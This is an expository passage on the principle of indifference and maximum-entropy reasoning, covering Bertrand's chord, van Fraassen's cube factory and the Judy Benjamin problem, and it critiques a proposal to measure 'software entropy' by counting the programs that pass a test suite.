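The best-known counterexample is the Judy Benjamin problem, which Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy is a soldier lost on an exercise. Her map has a Red half and a Blue half, each split into a headquarters area and a second-company area, and she gives each of the four areas a credence of 1/4. An officer then radios that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. The message seems to have no bearing on whether she is in Red or Blue. But if she changes her credences as little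 as possible, as measured by relative entropy, her credence in Red falls from 0.5 to 0.467.

Judy's credence in Red would fall by the same amount if the odds were 1 to 3, and any uneven odds would lower it. If she knew that such a message was coming, she would know in advance that it could lower her credence in Red but never raise it. The analyst had the same difficulty with chicken.

Lukits replies that an intuitive approach supports the MaxEnt answer and that its opponents misuse assumptions about independence. If the officer had said that Judy was certainly not in Red's second-company area, conditionalization would reduce her credence in Red to 1/3. Odds of 3 to 1 are weaker evidence against that area, so the smaller fall that MaxEnt gives may be reasonable. But the right answer also depends on why the officer sent the message, which someone who maximises entropy using only the stated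 odds ignores. If the officer always reports the odds within Red, and those odds have nothing to do with where Judy is, her credence in Red should stay at 1/2.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, describe cases where MaxEnt gives results that seem unacceptable. A reply, *On an objective basis for the maximum entropy principle*, argues that results in information theory give the MaxEnt solution to their example a stronger basis than their alternative has.

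### From a sample average to a constraint

MaxEnt starts from constraints on probabilities, but people usually have data. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that they need a further rule to turn the data into constraints. The usual rule sets an expected value equal to the sample average, and Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory.

The usual rule of setting the expected value equal to the sample average causes difficulty when the sample is small. If someone throws a die once and gets a six, the average is 6, and the only distribution with that expected value makes a six certain on the next throw. Ten throws that average 4.5 are also weak evidence, since a fair die would average at least 4.5 about one time in 25. An analyst could allow for chance by requiring only that the expected value lie within two standard errors of the sample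 average, or between about 3.4 and 5.6. That range includes 3.5, so MaxEnt would give every face a probability of 1/6, whereas under the usual rule it gives a six a probability of 0.347. Whether the result is uniform therefore depends on the rule, and the maximum entropy principle doesn't determine which rule to use. The difficulty is less visible in Jaynes's problem because it specifies a very large number of throws.

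The choice of average also matters. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) argues that MaxEnt is reliable only when the known averages are those of a sufficient statistic of the true model, which is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to choosing between the distributions the model allows. The average number of spots is sufficient if each face is more probable than the one before by a constant ratio. It isn't sufficient if the die might instead be weighted towards six alone, because either kind of die could produce the same average. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that this dependence on the right constraints undermines the view of MaxEnt as a fundamental principle of rational inference.

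### Williamson's objective Bayesianism

The philosopher Jon Williamson accepts much of this and still defends MaxEnt as a norm of belief. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) sets out three norms. Degrees of belief should be probabilities, they should fit the available evidence about physical probabilities, and they should otherwise be sufficiently even across the basic propositions that a person can express. The paper justifies all three by the aim of minimising worst-case expected loss.

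Where MaxEnt and conditionalization conflict, Williamson gives MaxEnt priority. On his view, a person whose evidence changes should recalculate their credences from their total evidence, and conditionalization is correct only when it gives the same result. This removes the inconsistency for anyone willing to give up conditionalization as a general rule, but most Bayesians regard that rule as more secure than MaxEnt.

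The second norm limits what the third can support. If a tester at the cinema learns that 90% of programmers whose work passes at age 30 write `age >= 18`, and has no other relevant evidence, the tester should have a credence of 0.9 in that program and divide only the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others.

### Keeping a set of distributions

Some critics object that all these defences choose one distribution when the evidence allows many. The alternative is to keep every distribution that agrees with the evidence. The statistician Peter Walley developed this approach at length in a 1991 book, and supporters of the approach call the resulting probabilities imprecise. In the restaurant example, an average price of $1.75 allows burgers to be anywhere from 25% to 62.5% of orders, chicken from 0% to 75%, and fish from 0% to 37.5%. For Jaynes's die, the probability of a six can be anything from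 0 to 0.7.

A set of probability distributions can express uncertainty that a single uniform distribution leaves out. For the chain's 1,000 programs, the set allows that the suppliers all copied the same line or that they worked independently, so the tester can say only that between 0 and 1,000 programs are faulty.

But a large enough set of distributions makes learning impossible. Suppose the tester inspects 900 of the programs and finds them all sound. The original set included a distribution in which the first 900 were certain to be sound and the last 100 certain to be faulty, and nothing in the inspection counts against it. The probability that the next program is sound can still be anything from 0 to 1. Supporters of imprecise probability deal with this by starting with a smaller set. Walley proposed one that ignores the order of inspection and limits how much weight any prior can have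 relative to the data. With a common setting, its range also starts at 0 to 1, but narrows to 0.998 to 1 after 900 sound programs. The smaller set is again a choice not required by the evidence, though it affects the answer less as data accumulate.

Before any inspections, a tester who reports a credence of 1/2 that a program is sound should accept a bet on it at slightly better than even odds. A tester who reports a range from 0 to 1 can decline to bet either way. If the second tester had to announce a single forecast and were scored with a logarithmic penalty, the uniform forecast would still be the safest, by Grünwald and Dawid's result. The tester could announce it without believing that half of such programs are sound.

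## Equal over what? How the answer depends on the description

A forecaster who gives each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n has already decided how to divide the possibilities. The same forecast can be uneven under a different division. This objection applies to maximum entropy, which needs a reference measure, and to the postulate of equal a priori probabilities, which relies on volume in positions and momenta.

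### The cube factory

The best-known example is van Fraassen's cube factory. We know only that the factory makes cubes with sides of at most 1 metre. What is the probability that the next cube's side is shorter than half a metre?

If all side lengths up to 1 metre are equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a metre has faces of 1/4 of a square metre, and the largest possible face is 1 square metre, so if all face areas are equally probable the answer is 1/4. Its volume is 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally probable the answer is 1/8. In general, if the side raised to the power k is uniform, the answer is (1/2)^k. By choosing k, someone could defend any answer between 0 and 1.

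Side length, area and volume describe the same cubes, and we are equally ignorant of all three. Schwarz says in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle of indifference gives equal probability to alternatives that are similar in some respect, and that the tricky part is to explain which respect matters. Dividing the range into a list of alternatives doesn't help, because we could use two equal steps of length or eight equal steps of volume.

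### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then pick a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? Bertrand found three answers:

- Start the chord at one corner of the triangle. It can leave at any angle from 0 to 180 degrees to the circle's edge, and it is longer than the side if it passes between the other two corners, which are 60 degrees apart as seen from the first. If all angles are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
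- Choose the chord's direction, then its distance from the centre. It is longer than the side if that distance is less than half the radius. If all distances are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than the side if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

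*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with indifference if indifference requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference.

### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem had a single answer. His argument starts from a rule he had stated in 1968, that if we know the same things about two problems, we should assign the same priors in both. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) observes that Bertrand's question specifies neither the size of the circle nor its position. If the question has a definite answer, that answer must therefore be the same for a slightly larger circle, or for one slightly to the left. He illustrated this by imagining someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor.

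Suppose a second circle has the same centre and half the radius. A straw that crosses both circles forms chords with the same midpoint. If size makes no difference, the share of long chords, meaning those longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in their circle, must be the same in each circle. The distribution that gives 1/3 fails because about 48% of the straws that cross the smaller circle would form long chords in it. The distributions that pass are those in which the midpoint falls within a fraction a of the radius with probability a^q, for some positive q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q, the same formula as for the cubes. Bertrand's answers of 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to q = 1 and q = 2.

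If the circle moves sideways while the straw stays where it is, the midpoint of the chord changes. Jaynes showed that the midpoints can have the same distribution in both circles only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes attributed the match to the tosser's limited skill rather than to ignorance, since having no reason to prefer one event to another "is not enough to make them occur equally often". Any other distribution of straws would produce different results on different circles, and someone who can't reliably hit the circle can't control the straws well enough to produce such differences, though a precise machine could.

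Jaynes called this applying indifference to problems instead of events. It can produce a distribution that isn't uniform in any of the obvious variables. If a change of scale would leave our knowledge of the cubes the same, the density for the side L should be proportional to 1/L. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed this rule for positive quantities, because it takes the same form for a quantity and for any power of it. Suppose we also know that the sides are at least 10 centimetres long. The probability of a side under half a metre is then

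ln(0.5/0.1) / ln(1/0.1) ≈ 0.70,

whether we work with side, area or volume. But if the minimum is 1 millimetre, the probability is 0.90, and if there is no minimum, the rule gives no probability at all, because the total weight near zero is infinite. The symmetry removes the dependence on the variable, but we still need a lower limit, and van Fraassen's example doesn't include one.

Jaynes also said he could not solve a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. Given that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, what is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

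### Straws, darts and falling sticks

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Jaynes's argument about position depends on a long straw that crosses two circles and so links a chord of one to a chord of the other. Bertrand asked about the chords of a circle, and his question doesn't require them to lie on the same lines as the chords of other circles.

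*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory 2015) shows that other procedures give other answers under the same symmetries of rotation, size and position. Suppose we throw a dart and draw the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, the reverse of what happens with straws. If the circle's position must make no difference, the dart is now equally likely to land in any two equal areas of the circle, and the answer is 1/4.

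To get 1/3, Drory chose a random point on the edge of a circle, stood a thin stick upright there and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords (33.9%) were long. If the probability were 1/2, a result that low would occur less than once in a hundred million experiments. Jaynes's experiment and Drory's both confirmed their predictions because each used the procedure its prediction described.

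One response, which Louis Marinoff developed in 1994, is that Bertrand's question combines several questions, each with its own answer. Van Fraassen had already objected that this gives up the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into definite probabilities, and we no longer need it if someone tells us which quantity is uniform.

We could also assign equal probabilities to the procedures. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.361. But Drory describes two ways of getting 1/3, one with a spinning needle and one with a falling stick. If we count them separately, the average of the four answers is 17/48, or about 0.354. Shackel argues that the paradox recurs at this level, because there are infinitely many probability distributions over chords and no natural way to weight them equally.

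Supporters of indifference accept that the question needs more detail. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), get a unique answer by stating the problem unambiguously and applying indifference where the randomness enters. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a reply to Shackel, also reaches a unique answer once the geometry is specified, but concedes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". On that view, whether we call the paradox solved or the question incomplete is largely a matter of taste, and anyone who needs a number has to supply the missing detail either way.

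### Defences of indifference

The philosopher Roger White argues that the cube factory doesn't refute the principle of indifference. Suppose our evidence supports "the side is under half a metre" and "the side is over half a metre" equally, and also supports the lowest eighth of the possible volumes and the next eighth equally. A side under half a metre is the same as a volume in the lowest eighth. It follows that our evidence supports "the side is over half a metre" no more than it supports the second eighth of the volumes, even though a side over half a metre covers that eighth and the six above it. This is absurd, and we reached it without assigning any probabilities, so White concludes that we misjudged the evidence and that the principle is not to blame. This rescues the principle, but it doesn't identify which judgment was wrong, so we still don't know whether to answer 1/2 or 1/8.

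Greg Novack also defends the principle, but accepts that the evidence is balanced in each comparison. Novack denies that if the evidence is balanced between A and B, and between B and C, it must be balanced between A and C. Similarly, two neighbouring shades of paint can look the same, and the second can look the same as a third, even though the first and third look different. On this version, the principle only forbids being more confident in one of two claims when we have no more reason to believe it than the other. But if one credence equals a second and the second equals a third, the first equals the third, so no single set of credences can follow the principle in every comparison. Critics add that the evidence for two claims may be impossible to compare, rather than balanced.

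*Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises a separate argument by White that complete ignorance about a claim calls for a credence of 1/2. In the argument, a fair coin has a claim on one side and its denial on the other. Someone who knows which is true has put the true statement on the heads side and hidden which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so the claim is true if and only if the coin landed heads, and our credence in the claim must now equal our credence in heads. White argues that the toss gave us no evidence about either, so both credences should be what they were before. Our credence in heads was 1/2, so our credence in the claim should have been 1/2 too.

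Supporters of imprecise credences can reply that our credence in heads should become as imprecise as our credence in the claim. Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also concludes that White's defence of indifference fails. The argument also runs into difficulty when we apply it to several claims at once. Suppose we know nothing about whether a cube is small, medium or large. The argument would give each of the three claims a credence of 1/2, but the three credences have to add up to 1.

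John Norton instead concludes from such cases that no single probability function represents complete ignorance, and that the paradoxes come from trying to make one do so. If we are completely ignorant, we have no more reason to believe "small" than "medium", or than "medium or large". A probability function can't treat all these claims alike, because the probability of "medium or large" is the sum of the probabilities of "medium" and "large". In *Problems for Probability*, Norton contrasts this with dice, where the probabilities are unambiguous because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously.

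Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, reports that philosophers widely reject the principle because of these paradoxes, though some have tried to rescue it with imprecise credences. Williamson (2018) defends it as a way to minimise worst-case expected loss, but that defence also needs a list of outcomes first. Dividing the cubes into two classes by length makes 1/2 the safest forecast for a short side, while dividing them into eight classes by volume makes it 1/8.

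### A limit on every rule of inference

Changing the vocabulary can have the same effect as changing the variable. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider an object we know nothing about. If the only relevant word in our language is "colourful", MaxEnt gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. Suppose we instead have the words "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of those colours. Seven of the eight possible combinations are then colourful, so MaxEnt gives a probability of 7/8.

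The same thing can happen when we do have information. Suppose half of all birds fly. With the words "bird" and "flies", MaxEnt gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities (a flying bird, a bird that doesn't fly, and something else), and the probability is 2/3.

Halpern and Koller asked whether any rule could avoid this dependence on the description. They define a change of representation as a translation from one vocabulary to another that preserves all logical relations between claims. A rule is representation-independent if no such translation changes its conclusions. They prove that if our information only rules possibilities out, a representation-independent rule can add almost nothing to logic. For any claim the information leaves open, the rule can conclude only that its probability is between 0 and 1. A passed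 test only rules possibilities out, so no representation-independent rule can turn a list of passed tests into a useful probability that a program is sound.

Suppose a rule gives "colourful" a probability of α, strictly between 0 and 1, when we have no information. Translating "colourful" as "red" preserves the logic, so "red" must also get α, and so must "blue" and "green". If an object can have only one colour, "red, blue or green" gets 3α. But that phrase is also a legitimate translation of "colourful", so it should get α, and 3α can't equal α when α is greater than 0.

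The result is less strict when the information includes probabilities. Halpern and Koller construct a representation-independent rule that, given only that some claim has a probability of at least 1/4, raises the lower bound to 1/3. This goes beyond what logic implies, but it is hard to see why anyone would want such a rule. They also prove that a representation-independent rule can't treat unrelated matters as independent by default, as MaxEnt does.

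Halpern and Koller partly accept that the choice of vocabulary carries information and should affect the answer. But they describe two agents, one with a temperature sensor and the other with a colour sensor, neither of which has made an observation yet. It would be odd for the agents to disagree about the distance to a tree just because their sensors differ. Their compromise is to choose which translations should make no difference. We might allow "colourful" to become "red, blue or green" but not allow "red" to become "sparrow". If the priors agree under the chosen translations, conditionalization keeps them in agreement, so we have to choose the translations before any evidence arrives.

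### How physicists chose between two counts

Experiments can sometimes settle which description to use. Suppose two particles of the same kind are each in one of two boxes. If we count the particles separately, there are four arrangements, as with Laplace's two coins. If swapping the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement, there are only three. Equal probabilities then give different predictions:

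| Kind of count | Both in the left box | One in each | Both in the right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles counted separately | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bosons | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Particles of light are bosons, and electrons are fermions. No two electrons can be in the same quantum state, and each box in the table stands for one such state.

Measurements of the infrared light from hot bodies in 1900 agreed with a formula by Max Planck and contradicted an earlier one by Wilhelm Wien. In 1924 the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose derived Planck's formula by counting arrangements that differ only by a swap of light particles as one arrangement. Counting those arrangements separately leads to Wien's formula. Einstein extended Bose's method to atoms and predicted that, at very low temperatures, a large share of them would gather in a single state. Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman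 produced a gas of rubidium atoms in this condition in 1995.

The difference grows with the number of particles. If 100 particles share two states, the probability that all of them are in the left one is less than one in 10^30 when we count them separately, but 1/101 for bosons. In an ordinary box, the two counts nearly agree because the box contains a huge number of quantum states. With just 1,000 states in each half, the probability of finding two bosons on the left is 0.2501, compared with 0.25 when we count them separately, so separate counting works well for a gas at room temperature.

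Someone who knew nothing about quantum mechanics could have treated either the four arrangements or the three as equally likely. MaxEnt would have given equal probabilities over whichever list they used. Physicists chose between the two counts by measuring light and atoms, and found that the correct one depends on the kind of particle.

### What gives "equiprobable" a definite meaning

For a gas, one reason to prefer positions and momenta is that, by Liouville's theorem, a distribution uniform in them stays uniform as the gas evolves.

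For a pack of cards, a symmetry serves the same purpose. Jaynes points out that if some poker hands are more probable than others, the probability of a given hand must depend on the order of the cards before the shuffle. Most people would then say that the dealer hadn't shuffled properly. We can therefore check whether the hands are equally probable by checking how well the cards were shuffled.

For chords and cubes, we need to know the procedure that produces them. If the factory casts its cubes from molten metal and is equally likely to pour any volume up to the maximum, the answer is 1/8. If a worker sets the side length with a dial that is equally likely to stop anywhere, the answer is 1/2.

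People can also agree on a list. Two forecasters who agree to divide the cubes into eight classes by volume will both answer 1/8, but their agreement gives them no reason to expect one cube in eight to be that small. In software, the list could contain source texts, the functions that programs compute, or the weights of a neural network, and calling programs equiprobable has no definite meaning until someone chooses a list.

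## Equal probability for all programs that pass a test suite

Developers have long used "software entropy" loosely for the disorder that builds up in a program as people modify it. Fotinós and Cabral wanted to define the phrase in the same form as entropy in physics. They choose a list of source texts made up of the W valid programs up to a given length that pass all the tests.

The definition needs a probability for each text. They write μ for the unknown distribution of what programmers produce under a given set of tests, so μ(p) is the probability that programmers end up with the text p. The software entropy is then

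H = −Σ μ(p) log μ(p),

where the sum runs over the W passing texts. Because μ is unknown, they work with the upper limit, log W, which H would reach only if programmers wrote every passing text equally often.

### From the postulate to maximum entropy

Fotinós and Cabral cite Tolman's statement of the postulate as a precedent for treating the W texts as equiprobable. They don't adopt the usual physical argument for the postulate, which assumes that a system is ergodic, meaning that it spends time in each region of its space in proportion to the region's size. They say this assumption is not appropriate for programmers' edits.

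The obstacle to assigning equal probability to all programs that pass a test suite is that programmers edit with a purpose. They could reach any program by deleting everything and typing something else, but they keep a version that works, undo a change that breaks it, and never try most of the possible texts. A project with 10,000 saved versions contains at most 10,000 distinct texts. A gas also visits only a small sample of its microstates, but nearly all microstates give the same pressure, whereas programs that pass the same tests can differ in whether they are sound, which is the property a tester cares about.

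Random edits come closer to the physical picture. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted and swapped instructions in a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines, keeping a variant only if it still passed the tests. After 250 rounds they had 100 working variants, each 250 edits from the original. The passing programs around the original therefore form a region that a process can move through in small steps, but this process did not explore it evenly. Variants that tolerated more mutations left more surviving descendants, so the population drifted towards them. The programs also grew longer unless the team capped their length.

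The postulate also applies only to systems in equilibrium. Fotinós and Cabral themselves compare software development to a driven system out of equilibrium, because the code and the tests both keep changing.

They turn instead to MaxEnt, which gives every passing text a credence of 1/W, regardless of how often programmers write it. But this applies only to someone who knows nothing relevant beyond the test results. Anyone who has read a few programs knows more than that about μ, such as that programmers rarely fill their comments with random characters.

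### The Astroalign experiment

Fotinós and Cabral can't count W for a real program, so they count mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate change. Each mutant that still passes the tests is a nearby microstate. They chose Astroalign, a Python package that aligns two images of the sky by matching triangles of stars, because one of them had helped write it and knew what each test was for. Its 29 tests ran 97.45% of the code. The experiment used 463 mutants generated by an existing tool called Cosmic Ray.

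To imitate the growth of a test suite, they switched the tests on one after another and counted the mutants, Wᵢ, that survived the first i tests. With no tests, all 463 survive, and the natural logarithm of their number is about 6.1. The effect of adding one more test is

ΔS = log Wᵢ − log Wᵢ₊₁,

so a test that kills half of the remaining mutants lowers the curve by 0.69, however many there were. How much a test lowers the curve can depend on its place in the order, since earlier tests may already have killed the mutants it would catch.

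The curve falls overall as tests accumulate. In principle it could never rise, because a new test can only remove survivors. In practice, a program that uses random numbers may fail a test on one run and pass it on the next, and some mutants run so long that they time out. Cosmic Ray counts these timeouts as kills, while Fotinós and Cabral count them separately and show them as error bars.

Fotinós and Cabral describe the curve as an upper bound on entropy, though they acknowledge that mutants explore only the neighbourhood of the existing program. Its values don't limit the entropy of what programmers write, because the surviving mutants are a tiny part of the W passing texts and the logarithm of their number is far below log W. The curve would be an upper bound only if programmers were certain to write only mutants of the original program.

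They also gave each test a weight,

αᵢ = |Kᵢ| / Σ|Kⱼ|,

where |Kᵢ| is the number of mutants credited to test i. Most tests had weights around 0.04, a smaller group had weights around 0.005, and two had a weight of zero. The two with zero weight covered unusual cases in which Astroalign never reaches the triangle matching. Tests with low weights checked input formats and type conversions, and those with high weights mostly ran the core algorithm. Code coverage, the usual measure of a test's reach, hardly distinguished the first two kinds. The tests of unusual cases each ran between 20% and 27% of the lines, and the format tests ran 26.5%, while each test of the core algorithm ran more than 74%.

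The paper defines Kᵢ in two ways, however. In the text, it is the set of mutants that only test i kills. In the caption to the chart of weights, it is the set that test i kills when run alone. If two tests kill the same 100 mutants and no other test kills any of them, each test's Kᵢ contains all 100 under the caption's definition and none under the text's. It isn't clear which definition the chart uses. Tests that each run most of the code are unlikely to kill many mutants that no other test kills, so their high weights fit the caption's definition. But the paper explains the low weights by saying that other tests kill the same mutants, which fits the text's definition.

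### What depends on equal probabilities

The limit H ≤ log W holds for every μ, so it requires no assumption about programmers. But the entropy can rise while the limit falls. Suppose four programs pass the cinema's test at age 30. The program `age > 18` has a probability of 94%, because most programmers misunderstood the requirement, and the other three have 2% each. The entropy is 0.4 bits and the limit is 2 bits. The cinema then adds a test at age 18, which eliminates `age > 18`. The three remaining programs are equally probable, so the entropy rises to 1.6 bits and the limit falls to the same figure.

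In *Entropy and Software Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Fotinós and Cabral don't cite, Yang (2011) measures a set of tests by how much it reduces entropy on average across its possible results. This average reduction is never negative. In the example, the program has a 94% chance of failing the new test, which would identify it as `age > 18` and leave no uncertainty, and a 6% chance of passing, which would leave 1.6 bits. The expected entropy therefore falls from 0.4 bits to about 0.1. Unlike log W, this calculation needs probabilities for the possible programs.

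Estimating the probability of a defect also requires more than log W. If D is the set of passing texts that contain a defect, then

P(defect) = Σ μ(p), summed over the texts in D.

The probability of a defect equals |D|/W, the defective share of the passing texts, if all W texts are equally probable. It could also equal |D|/W by coincidence, if programmers happened to write the defective texts, taken together, in proportion to their number. Fotinós and Cabral mistakenly tie the probability of a defect to the benign share of the passing programs, which, with equal probabilities, is the probability that there is no defect.

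Someone who accepts equal probabilities still has to find |D|. Schulte and colleagues distinguish the programs that pass a test suite from those that meet the specification, and note that nobody knows the relative size of the two sets. In 22 programs, an average of 36.8% of random mutations left all the test results unchanged. The team examined 35 such mutants of a bubble-sort program by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Most differed from the original only in spacing, in the values of variables that didn't affect the result, or in doing redundant work. So a large number of mutants that pass the tests doesn't by itself indicate defects. But each of these mutants was one random edit away from a correct program, and the proportion of passing programs that are correct could be very different among programs that people write from scratch.

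### Shorter programs leave room for longer comments

Giving every text the same probability favours short programs. Python ignores everything on a line after a `#` sign, so adding a comment there doesn't change what a program does. If texts have a maximum length, a shorter program leaves more characters free for a comment, and each of those characters can take any of 95 printable values. A program that is k characters shorter than another therefore has about 95^k times as many commented versions, or about 6 × 10^19 times as many for k = 10.

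A one-character difference in program length is enough to change the cinema's results. The programs `age > 17` and `age > 18` are each one character shorter than `age >= 18` and `age >= 17`, so they have about 95 times as many commented versions. The probability that a program is sound then depends on which tests it has passed.

| Ages tested | Faulty program that still passes | Probability of soundness, counting each program once | Probability of soundness, counting texts |
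|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 18 | `age >= 17` | 67% | 99% |
| 30 and 17 | `age > 18` | 67% | 50% |

In both cases, two correct programs and one faulty one remain. Counting texts gives a better or worse result depending on whether the faulty program is longer or shorter, and its length is unrelated to how often programmers make either mistake.

Handling an extra case usually takes extra characters, so counting texts often puts careful programs at a disadvantage. Suppose the cinema also wants to reject ages of 130 or more as typing errors, but has no test for them. Adding this check changes `age > 17` to `17 < age < 130`, which is six characters longer. The program without the check has about 700 billion times as many commented versions. If the cinema gave every text equal probability, it would be almost certain that the programmer had forgotten the check, even if every programmer it hired had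 remembered.

Deleting the comments before counting would still leave a similar imbalance from unused code and long variable names. To remove such differences, we have to decide which texts count as the same program. Yang lists the possible behaviours of a system, so two programs that behave identically count as one, whatever their comments.

Padding also makes the limit on entropy less informative. Each character added to the maximum program length multiplies W by about 95 and raises log W by about 6.6 bits, even if nobody writes a longer program.

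### The case for a uniform default

The strongest argument for equal probabilities is that a uniform forecast has the smallest worst-case loss when a forecaster must guess the exact text and faces a logarithmic penalty. This holds regardless of how often programmers write each text. But the guarantee covers only guesses about the text, so the forecaster can still be overconfident that the program has no defects. In the first row of the table, equal probabilities for texts produced 99% confidence that the program was sound, when a third of the remaining programs were faulty.

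Equal weights are more useful for comparing test suites. If one suite includes all of another's tests and more, every program that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one, so the larger suite is at least as strict whatever μ is. How much stricter it is depends on the weights, because a test that catches one common mistake may be more useful than a test that catches fifty mistakes that programmers never make. If neither suite includes the other, the weights can determine which one looks better. Counting all passing programs equally is a simple convention for such comparisons, but the resulting score is not the probability that the product has a defect.

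A uniform default is also easier to defend when nothing is known about μ, but researchers know a lot about how people and language models write code.

### How people and language models write code

In 2012, Abram Hindle and colleagues proposed what researchers now call the naturalness hypothesis, that real code is repetitive enough for statistical language models to predict it well. These models assign a probability to each successive token (a word, number or symbol), and entropy measures how unpredictable the tokens are to the model on average. According to *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), simple models of this kind give the programming language Java an entropy about 3 to 4 bits lower than English. A 3-bit difference is like choosing each token from one-eighth as many equally probable options.

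Some of this predictability comes from the grammar of the programming language. That part doesn't count against equal probabilities, because Fotinós and Cabral exclude ungrammatical texts before counting. The evidence on how much grammar contributes seems mixed. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites a finding that syntax tokens make code look more predictable, but *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* cites one in which the gap in predictability between code and English widened after researchers removed the syntax markers. Grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found similar repetitiveness in legal and technical writing and in English written as a second language, none of which has to compile.

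*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) compared buggy code with its corrections in ten Java projects and found that the buggy code was generally harder for a language model to predict. If this holds more widely, counting all program texts equally would tend to overestimate how often programmers write faulty ones.

The unevenness is easiest to see in choices that have little effect on the result. Programs that use random numbers often set a seed, which makes the random sequence repeatable, and programmers generally don't care which number they use. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 Python submissions to Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. In May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, a number made famous by Douglas Adams's comic novel, at least once. The share was about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and it has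 risen faster since. If all texts were equally probable, 42 would be no more common than any other two-digit seed. Burtch also found that submissions had become more alike in wording, but found no such change in how contestants approached the problems.

Language models on their own produce a narrower range of programs than people do. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, measured this with a score calculated as the exponential of an entropy. It can be read as the number of completely different, equally common solutions that would be as diverse as the actual ones. They asked each of 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems. The most varied model scored 4.84 on average, compared with 14.27 for human solutions, even though there were only about half as many human solutions per problem. (The benchmark favours problems that people had solved with clearly different algorithms,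 so the human score may be higher than usual.)

Asking for varied solutions helps, but even the best strategy Jangra and Muresan tried reached only about 70% of human diversity. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model are highly similar, and that combining models adds mostly superficial variety. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that code from one model resembles code from other models more than it resembles human code. The models' functions also had roughly half as many lines as people's. If a company replaces its programmers with a language model and keeps the same tests, W stays the same but μ changes.

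The share of sound programs can change too. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected programs that people had submitted to a contest site years earlier, and had 14 language models write programs for the same three tasks. They kept every model-written program that passed at least one test case, but only the first such program from each person in each programming language. The table shows how many of these passed all the test cases.

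| Task | People | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the longest of a set of number sequences | 52% | 96% | 49% |
| List the prime factors of a factorial | 74% | 12% | 32% |
| Decide whether a number divides a factorial | 59% | 76% | 16% |

If every program that passed at least one test case were equally probable, the figures in each row would be about the same. Instead, commercial models did far better than people on the first task and far worse on the second, apparently because they didn't produce the exact output format the tests required. No single value for the share of possible programs that are sound could predict all three results in the same row.

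Almeida and colleagues assume equal probabilities when they calculate average reliability, but only for the programs in their collections. A program drawn at random from a collection reflects the habits of the people or models that wrote it, unlike one drawn at random from all possible texts.

### Patches that pass the tests

Research on automatic repair shows how much information about what programmers write can help. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examines two systems that generate many possible patches for a fault and look for one that passes the tests. The study covered 69 faults in eight large programs. For seven of the programs, the patches that passed typically included hundreds of wrong ones for every correct one, and sometimes a thousand. For the eighth, PHP, the ratio was only tens to one, which Long and Rinard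 attribute to its much larger test suite.

If every passing patch were equally probable, the first to pass would usually be wrong. One of the systems, Prophet, instead ranks patches by features learned from successful human patches. Its basic search included a correct patch for 19 of the 69 faults, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of those. The ranking couldn't help with the other 50, because the search included no correct patches for them.

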